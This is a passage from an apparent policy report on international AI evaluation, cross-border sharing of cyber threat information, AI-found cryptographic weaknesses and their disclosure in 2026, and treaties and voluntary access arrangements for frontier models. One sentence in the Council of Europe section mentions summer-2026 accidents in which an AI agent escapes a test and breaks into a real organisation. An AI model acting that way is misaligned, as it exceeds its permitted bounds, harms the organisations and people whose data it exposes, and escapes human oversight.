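*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but no report shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some of the work, and that both countries may have chosen their roles.

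When a new model comes out, an institute that has only written or translated tasks may be unable to repeat the test by itself and will have to wait for AISI or another institute to publish. The automated graders were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya, where people speak Kiswahili, had little control over how the graders worked.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the American institute, CAISI, wrote software used in the hacking part of the third. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, discuss no later joint exercise. The network has therefore not published a joint test of Mythos, Astra or any other model from 2026.

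#### Why methods are easier to share

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how outside testers should choose existing tests, run them and check for errors. It does not cover AI agents, attempts to get around safeguards, or the interpretation of results, and an agency assessing a model's hacking ability needs guidance on all three. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next guides will pay particular attention to agents.

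Methods are the easiest for institutes to share because they rarely belong to a provider. AISI can explain how to set a token limit without revealing anything about OpenAI's next model, but it cannot give Japan's institute access to that model, because OpenAI decides who may use it. Open models don't require such permission, which helps explain why the network used them for its hacking tests and why AISI and CAISI could jointly assess China's Kimi K3.

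Findings about a restricted model are harder to share. A detailed report could show attackers how to get around the model's safeguards, and the provider may have made confidentiality a condition of access. The tests can also be sensitive, because a model trained on the questions may score highly without having the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI reports that Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive cyber datasets and ways around safeguards.

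### What the G7 and NATO have agreed

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Its national cybersecurity agencies met in Paris on 27 May 2026 and made AI one of four priorities for the year. In its declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) aimed for a shared understanding of the risks that advanced AI creates and the risks to AI systems themselves. It recommended fixing the most critical flaws first. It set no terms for access to models and did not require members to share what they learn from them.

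The group's most practical result on AI is a guide to software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a product. Germany's BSI and its Italian counterpart negotiated it, according to ANSSI's *G7* (2026). An AI system may depend on a model, datasets and software from several suppliers. If someone finds a flaw in one component, a hospital with a complete list can check whether its system uses that component, instead of having to ask the manufacturer and wait. The guide is voluntary, and it helps only if suppliers keep their lists up to date.

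G7 leaders discussed access to models at their summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the US order. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that they considered a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. They agreed only to coordinate more closely and to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts study the effects of frontier AI. The "trusted partners" that Washington allowed to use Mythos 5 later that month were all American organisations.

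The G7 leaders wanted financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks of frontier models, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). This would help a central bank that has no model of its own, if the companies are willing to share what they find using their models.

The European Commission also wants G7 members to cooperate on standards for frontier models and on evaluating them, through the G7's cybersecurity group and its digital and technology group. It invites members to help secure open-source software and to adapt how they handle flaws. The digital group does not appear to have published any agreement on access to frontier models. The cybersecurity group, where US allies are most likely to raise the subject of access, planned a second meeting for the autumn, before the United States takes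 over the group's presidency for 2027.

NATO does not appear to have published any agreement among its members on frontier models either. The European Commission plans to strengthen its exchanges with NATO on the opportunities and risks, partly through a NATO centre of excellence on AI that had not yet opened in July. NATO is reportedly a member of Project Glasswing, but its membership would give a model to NATO itself and not to each member's cybersecurity agency.

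### Why agencies cannot simply pass on what they learn

Suppose Anthropic tells Britain's NCSC about an unpatched flaw in hospital software that Singapore also uses. The NCSC may want to warn Singapore's CSA at once, but three kinds of restriction can delay or prevent the warning.

Anthropic may have shared the report in confidence. If the NCSC passes it on without asking, the agency may break a contract or lose Anthropic's trust, and Anthropic may share less next time. Providers have good reason to be strict, because each additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw could leak it.

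Secrecy laws are the second obstacle. If GCHQ knows that a foreign government is already exploiting the flaw, it may classify that information to protect its source. Only people with the right security clearance may then see it, and Britain needs an arrangement with the other country for protecting secrets before sharing it. The Five Eyes have long had such arrangements with one another, but many of the hospital staff who need to act have no clearance. An ordinary cyber memorandum does not remove these limits. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cyber Security Cooperation* with Singapore, for example, the two countries cooperate according to their own laws.

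The third is originator control, under which whoever supplied the information decides who else may receive it. CSA would have to ask the NCSC before telling Singapore's hospitals, and the NCSC might in turn have to ask Anthropic. Each request takes time, and the hospitals may need the information urgently.

Agencies can shorten this process by agreeing on the limits in advance. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. Information marked red is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share amber information with people in their own organisation, and usually its clients, who need to know it. They may share green information within a wider professional community, and may publish anything marked clear. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central banks, marked its statement on AI and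 cybersecurity as clear. The labels depend on trust and do not override secrecy laws or contracts.

An agency can also remove the sensitive details from a warning before sharing it. The NCSC could advise hospitals abroad to disconnect a product from the internet without explaining the flaw or naming the company that found it. Hospitals might hesitate to disconnect a useful system without knowing why, so this works best when they already trust the agency.

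The most direct solution is for the provider to warn several governments itself, as OpenAI's disclosure policy already allows. Singapore and several other countries asked AI companies for early warnings in October, AsiaOne reported. A company that agreed could tell CSA and the NCSC on the same day, and neither would need the other's permission to act. But a provider may be reluctant when a discovery affects national security. In December, Britain learned of one such discovery from the US government.

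## The cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in late 2026 and who was told

On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Britain's NCSC, which had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, confirmed it the next day. Neither government named the affected algorithms. The timing made the discovery easy to confuse with separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of the main standards replacing today's, and poses no practical danger at present.

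### What post-quantum standards are

When a browser connects to a bank, they must agree on a secret key over a network that anyone may be watching. The bank also proves its identity with a digital signature. Both steps have traditionally relied on RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is secure because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the result takes an ordinary computer far too long. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could recover them quickly and could also break elliptic-curve cryptography.

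The risk starts earlier, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the technology exists. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, in an announcement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

NIST has therefore published post-quantum standards, which run on ordinary computers but depend on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) explains.

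### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 16 November Anthropic gave its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. It also shared them with the US government before publishing them two weeks later. The panel released its review, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the day Anthropic published.

The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem size, n, increases. Suppose, ignoring constants, that an attack takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then multiplies the work by about 131,000. If the attack took 2ⁿ steps, the multiplier would have 78 digits. Increasing n would therefore add far less protection against this attack than designers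 of lattice systems had expected.

The constants make the attack useless in practice. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the comparison above does not apply to them directly. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether that will make real systems any easier to break.

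Anthropic found no faster way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit. CIRG recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that an algorithm can be replaced quickly.

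NIST (2026) responded on 3 December. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. NIST also promised an earlier timetable for retiring older algorithms. Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, thinks NIST was expressing confidence only with regard to the lattice papers, which would leave the unpublished weaknesses unexplained.

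### How news of the unpublished weaknesses spread

Private conversations between the companies and the US government began in the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. It is unclear whether the companies had found the weaknesses by then. Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had found them "in recent months" and reported them promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they reported them.

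| Who | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | From the summer | The companies' fast progress; the date of the reports on specific weaknesses is unpublished |
| NCSC | By 3 December | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
| Cloudflare | By 3 December | Details that its chief executive said he could not yet share |
| The public | 2 December | Some cryptography in use is affected |
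| The public | 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, in the underlying mathematics |

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that they saw no immediate, widespread threat from the discoveries. In its own announcement, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to start replacing their cryptography faster at once. The two messages are compatible because replacement takes years, and operators may need to start well before an attack becomes practical. Eight American technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed faster replacement that day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

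The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He referred to the NSA any questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment.

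In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

### What outsiders could work out

The NSA gave outsiders some clues in its guidance of 2 December. It told operators to look for several methods that are not on its current approved lists, including the 256-bit elliptic curves that many websites use. It suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet.

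Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic library of the Go programming language, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Valsorda also concluded that the attack works on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no leap in quantum hardware. This reading is plausible but unconfirmed. Garrett (2026) pointed out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean that it is insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026) add in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken or weakened.

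According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of these curves, was "broken". Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack needs less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is impractical. That meaning would fit VandeHei's account that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

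Other claims went further than the evidence. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026) describes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* as walking back the warning. Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

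### Why nobody can patch an algorithm

A program that follows the standard perfectly still has the weakness if the algorithm itself is weak. Fixing it means replacing the algorithm in every product that uses it, whereas the flaw in the medical image library in the earlier example could be fixed by correcting the code.

Both ends of a connection must also support the replacement. If a hospital switches its server to ML-KEM, an old scanner that supports only elliptic curves can no longer connect. The hospital must then replace the scanner or keep the weak method available. Some devices check software updates with a key built into their hardware, and that key may be impossible to change remotely. Even a complete switch does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

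Governments have therefore set deadlines years ahead. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish switching. Their most important systems must use post-quantum methods for agreeing keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. The NCSC wants British organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and did not change that date after the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems sooner, in the first half of 2027.

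Ordinary users may have to do very little. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that reputable services and devices with automatic updates will switch to it by themselves. Switching is harder for hospitals and power companies with old equipment.

### Vendors, deadlines and countries that learn late

An algorithm has no single vendor to prepare a fix in private, which ordinary coordinated disclosure relies on. NIST can withdraw approval for one, but it cannot update anyone's equipment. Companies such as Apple, Google and Cloudflare come closer to being the vendor because they can change the cryptography in a large share of phones, browsers and websites, so briefing Cloudflare early made sense. Open-source maintainers matter too, but one of them, Valsorda, had to interpret the public guidance.

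Anthropic published the lattice papers 14 days after sharing them with reviewers, but the companies have announced no date for releasing the unpublished weaknesses. The 90 days that Anthropic currently gives software maintainers would be too short, because the replacement takes years. But without a deadline, the companies and the US government could keep the details secret indefinitely. They do not seem to have fully agreed on timing, since VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

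In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses to the US government. They do not mention telling anyone else, including ENISA or any national agency in the EU. Britain then learned of the weaknesses through an intelligence relationship. A country without a similar channel would have had to wait for the 2 December announcement, unless the US government or one of the companies told it separately. OpenAI's usual disclosure policy would not have prevented it from telling foreign agencies directly.

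An agency that knew only what the public knew could tell hospitals to switch faster, but not which systems to replace first, and most hospitals cannot replace everything at once. Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms, so the NCSC may know more than the public, but classification would limit what it could tell British hospitals or foreign agencies.

Some people distrust the NSA's role because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an official would be unlikely to reveal an ally's secret codebreaking in a press briefing. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it finds. Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy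 and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

### The dispute over pausing the research

Some weeks before the public warning, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report that Faisal summarises. It reportedly wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

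VandeHei likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If this is accurate, the NSA has more influence over the companies than their published agreements with CAISI suggest.

There is a good case for keeping the method secret. Publishing it would help attackers immediately, while defenders would need years to replace the algorithm. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials also feared China could steal the work. Naming the algorithm without publishing the method would be less dangerous, but would still show other researchers where to look.

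Secrecy also has risks. Soghoian argues that people who don't know what is affected may panic and rush to replace their systems, which can take important services down. Experts who were briefed cannot correct the rumours. Johnson (2026) reports speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

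Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research, because adversaries can make similar discoveries anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement. The argument serves their interests, since a pause would restrict their work, but their discoveries also support it. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third with comparable models probably could too. The evidence would be stronger if both companies found the same weaknesses, but they have not said whether they did.

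A pause might still delay a foreign rival that planned to steal the results. It would also delay finding out which algorithms are safe, while governments and companies are choosing the ones they will rely on for decades. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July, researchers at the company used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did not harm users. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that, unless AI undermines all the hard problems, there "could not be a better time" for it to get good at this work.

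CIRG wants AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A small team working closely with the NSA would probably share less of this. Failed attacks also help people decide which algorithms to trust, so keeping a dangerous method secret is easier to justify than stopping the research.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards could stop independent cryptographers from testing algorithms with the best models, unless the companies exempt them, as they already do for vetted security teams.

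## How these arrangements differ from formal international agreements on AI

No formal international agreement on AI gives a government the right to use, test or keep a frontier model. The main treaty on AI deals with human rights and is not yet in force. The United Nations has created bodies to study and discuss AI, and the G7's code of conduct is voluntary. In 2026 Britain proposed a new international agreement, and the United States and China announced several understandings, but little of this exists in writing.

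### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must apply it to AI used by public authorities or by companies acting on their behalf. For companies' other uses of AI, each party can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), shows that Norway chose to apply the rules and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the convention adds little to what American providers must already do in Europe.

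The main duties concern risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have measures to identify, assess and reduce these risks, including, where appropriate, testing AI systems before first use. They must give people a way to complain when AI violates their rights. Each party also needs an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

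Parties to the convention exchange information about AI's significant effects "as appropriate". This could include a warning that a new model can break into hospital networks, but the convention does not specify what a party must share or set a deadline for sharing it.

Much of what security agencies do with frontier models falls outside the convention. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. For example, the convention would not restrict the NSA's use of Mythos against foreign adversaries.

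The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception fits the accidents of summer 2026 better than the AI Act's reference to tests in "real world conditions". An agent that escapes a test and breaks into a real organisation may well expose people's private data, even if nobody planned a trial outside the laboratory.

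The Dutch database lists 20 states and the EU as signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China, Australia, Singapore or South Korea. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* counted 16 countries after the first year, so only four more have signed since.

A state that signs the convention is not bound by its duties until it also ratifies. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

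### The UN's panel and the G7's code

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report summarising research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, and the Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can order anyone to do anything or test a company's model without the company's consent, and both are limited to non-military uses of AI.

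The panel could still help countries without an AI institute, because its reports are public and do not depend on an intelligence relationship. But a yearly report is too slow to warn a hospital about a model that appeared last month. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, which makes it less likely to share sensitive test results with them.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) is a political commitment that governments wrote and companies may choose whether to follow. Its eleven actions include testing models before release, protecting their weights from theft, and working towards sharing information about incidents with governments and other developers. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published companies' own reports on how they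 apply the code. These reports make companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not inspect the models to verify what the companies report.

The code covers some of the same topics as the EU's Code of Practice but has no law like the AI Act behind it, so a provider that ignores it risks only criticism.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan in September, when Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Britain may find that role hard while AISI depends on American companies for its most important tests.

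The compact is so far only a proposal. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published on 30 November, names four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

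The aim of quick incident reporting matches what Singapore and other countries asked of AI companies in October. Independent checks would extend work like AISI's to more countries, and Burnham offered to share the institute's expertise with them. None of the four aims concerns which countries may use a restricted model, and a provider could cite the last aim as a reason to admit fewer users.

The first aim may not be achievable at present. AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these details should show how much of the compact outsiders could check.

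The G20 already has a document on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, dated 2 September 2026 and issued under the American presidency. It opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. Burnham is asking the same governments to put safety first less than a year later.

### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments recorded these commitments in separate national statements rather than in one signed text. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers both commitments in the three sentences of its seventh item.

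The American and Chinese versions match closely but not completely. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as saying the next exchange would take place "by" November and the Chinese text as saying "in" November. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's text uses "AI" throughout.

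More important details are missing from both. Berkowitz could not tell which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline, but the hotline started from a more specific text, a memorandum that Washington and Moscow signed in 1963 with an annex specifying the cable routes and equipment.

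Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They published this just before the two governments released their statements, but it still holds. The two militaries may produce something firmer. They plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, but neither government has said whether it will cover AI.

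The understandings from the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are even less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish guardrails for AI safety, but no list of these guardrails is public. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes no such agreement, only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI's risks and keep AI under human control.

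US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a third version on television the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major" military operations. The difference matters for cyber defence because an AI agent that quietly breaks into a power company's network may be making a military decision without launching a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

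### The legal forms compared

The table compares one example of each form: the Council of Europe's convention, the Hiroshima code, the AI Act, Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's access programmes.

| | Treaty | Political declaration | Regional law | Memorandum | Access programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | States and the EU | G7 governments; companies may follow it | EU states; applies to providers selling there | One ministry and one company | The provider and each user |
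| Legal force | Binding once in force and ratified | None | Binding | None | Contract, mostly on the provider's terms |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Managing the risks of advanced AI | Safety and rights in the EU market | Research, testing and public services | Defensive use of restricted models |
| Access to models | None | None | For supervision only | "Priority" for AISI, undefined | Yes, for approved users |
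| Information duties | Reports between parties; exchanges "as appropriate" | Voluntary reports | Documents on demand; serious incidents | Technical exchange, undefined | Users let the provider keep data by default |
| Verification | National oversight bodies | None | The Commission can evaluate a model | None | The provider vets and monitors users |
| Remedy for breach | Talks between the parties | Criticism | Orders and fines | None in court | Loss of access; users may have contract claims |
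| Exit | About three to four months' notice | At any time | A provider must leave the EU market | 36-month term; no legal penalty for stopping early | Full terms unpublished |
| Publicity | Full text | Full text | Full text | Full text, but not any related contracts | Rules partly public, members mostly not |
| Time to conclude | About two years of talks; not yet in force | Five months | More than three years | Unpublished | From two days for an individual to 102 for ENISA |

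Only the arrangements in the last two columns offer models for testing or defence, and they also give a government the weakest legal protection. This is partly because states can promise each other only what they control, and few besides the United States and China have a leading provider within their borders.

### If a model disappears overnight

Suppose a Dutch water company uses a restricted American model to check the software that runs its pumps, and the model stops responding. The provider may have withdrawn it for its own reasons, or the US government may have ordered the provider to do so, as it did in June.

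Even if the convention were in force and the United States had ratified it, the water company could not raise a dispute under it, because only parties can. The EU could ask for negotiations or take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, which meets at the request of a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers. But the EU would struggle to name a broken rule, since no article obliges anyone to supply a model. If the US government had given the order, it could also cite the convention's exclusion for national security.

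The Hiroshima code would help even less, because a G7 government's only remedy under it would be to complain at the next meeting. The provider might even quote the code in its defence, since it recommends that developers deal with risks they discover after release. A government might have to wait up to a year to raise a complaint at the UN's Global Dialogue.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission could demand an explanation from the provider. If the model had caused a serious incident, the provider would have to report it without being asked. The Dutch authorities could then learn from the Commission whether the model had damaged anything before it vanished. But the Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market, and it cannot order a provider to put one back.

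If the Dutch government had a memorandum like Britain's, its officials would have someone to call that evening, which may be worth more than the right to convene a conference of the parties. They could not sue, however, and if the provider was under an American order, it could not grant their request and they would have to persuade the US government. Britain has had mixed results in doing this. The US government gave it no exemption in June, but later reversed its request to keep new models from AISI. It is unclear how far British lobbying brought about that reversal.

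Of the five, the water company itself could try to enforce only its contract with the provider. It would complain to the provider and then, if the terms allowed, go to court. Such contracts usually let a provider suspend service to comply with the law, so the company might recover its fees months later but would probably not regain access to the model.

An American court could in principle overturn the government's order, though no court is known to have ruled on the lawsuit that Legion, the legal technology company, brought in June. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts export decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A Dutch company with no American business would find it harder to make a case than Legion.

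So nobody has a legal right that would restore access to the model by Monday. A future agreement might more realistically require advance notice. With 30 days' warning, the water company could finish its most urgent checks and test a second model. Governments would certainly want an exception for emergencies, and the US government treated the situation in June as one, giving even Anthropic 90 minutes' notice.

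### Do voluntary arrangements prepare the way for treaties?

The first argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments choose informal agreements to act quickly, avoid ratification, keep their promises less visible and change them easily. All four reasons apply to frontier AI. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three within about five months, whereas amending the Council of Europe's convention requires every party to accept the change.

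Voluntary arrangements can also include countries that have not joined a treaty. South Korea and Singapore have not signed the convention, but both have agreed to work with Anthropic on testing its models. The Council of Europe, which produced the convention, also uses voluntary arrangements. In October it signed a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

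The claim that such cooperation builds trust for later treaties also has support. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that non-binding rules let states learn about a problem before committing themselves, and sometimes lead to binding ones. In nuclear safety, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines in 1985 on reporting accidents that could spread radiation across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments turned the guidelines into a treaty by September, and it entered into force in October.

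AI institutes may be doing similar groundwork. A treaty that limited models' hacking abilities would need a test whose results both sides accepted, and the institutes' joint exercises have shown that a wrong file name or a low token limit can easily distort a score. The United States and China planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). If they do, the exchange would be the best evidence for this argument, because these two governments trust each other least and have the most powerful models.

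Chernobyl also shows the limits of the argument, because the 1985 guidelines did not make Moscow warn its neighbours. Swedish monitoring stations detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Diplomats used the guidelines as a draft, but they were willing to finish it because of the disaster. Voluntary work on AI may likewise produce good methods without building trust.

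Much of the existing trust is also not between the governments that would sign a treaty. AISI's staff know engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but those relationships do not bind the White House. Anthropic was subject to the June order even though it had a testing agreement with CAISI.

### Do they take the place of binding rules?

Critics answer that voluntary arrangements suit those who already have power. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, because weaker states then find it harder to join forces. Frontier AI fits this pattern. Britain and Singapore each negotiated alone with a company that could refuse. Britain obtained a promise of priority access from Google DeepMind, while Singapore got no such promise from Anthropic. ENISA waited 156 days for a Mythos model, and most governments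 have no published arrangement.

A treaty would not automatically remove this inequality. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover access to models, and it also restricts which countries can join. A country that is outside the organisation and did not help write the convention needs an invitation, to which every existing party must consent. Access programmes have meanwhile become more open, and Anthropic's now takes applications from individuals.

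The other half of the criticism, that voluntary arrangements relieve the pressure for binding rules, is harder to prove. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), showed that states sometimes use non-binding rules to weaken binding ones, especially when powerful states disagree over who should gain. Britain has the best voluntary access of any foreign government and no dedicated AI law, but there is no evidence that AISI's access delayed legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international safeguards before it legislates at home, although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight.

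The June order is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite, that the public failure of a voluntary arrangement can increase demand for government action. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI and were urging their governments to act. Manthorpe wrote that Burnham and his team did not treat AI as a priority at that time. Five months later, as prime minister, Burnham promised to put it at the top of the G20's agenda.

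However, most government action after June took place outside treaties. South Korea began developing its own cybersecurity model, and the European Commission promised European computing power and a plan for the next cut-off. Both apparently concluded that a second supplier would protect them better than a promise from Washington. If so, the main alternative to a binding agreement on access is self-reliance, and voluntary programmes affect the prospects of such an agreement less than either side of the debate assumes.

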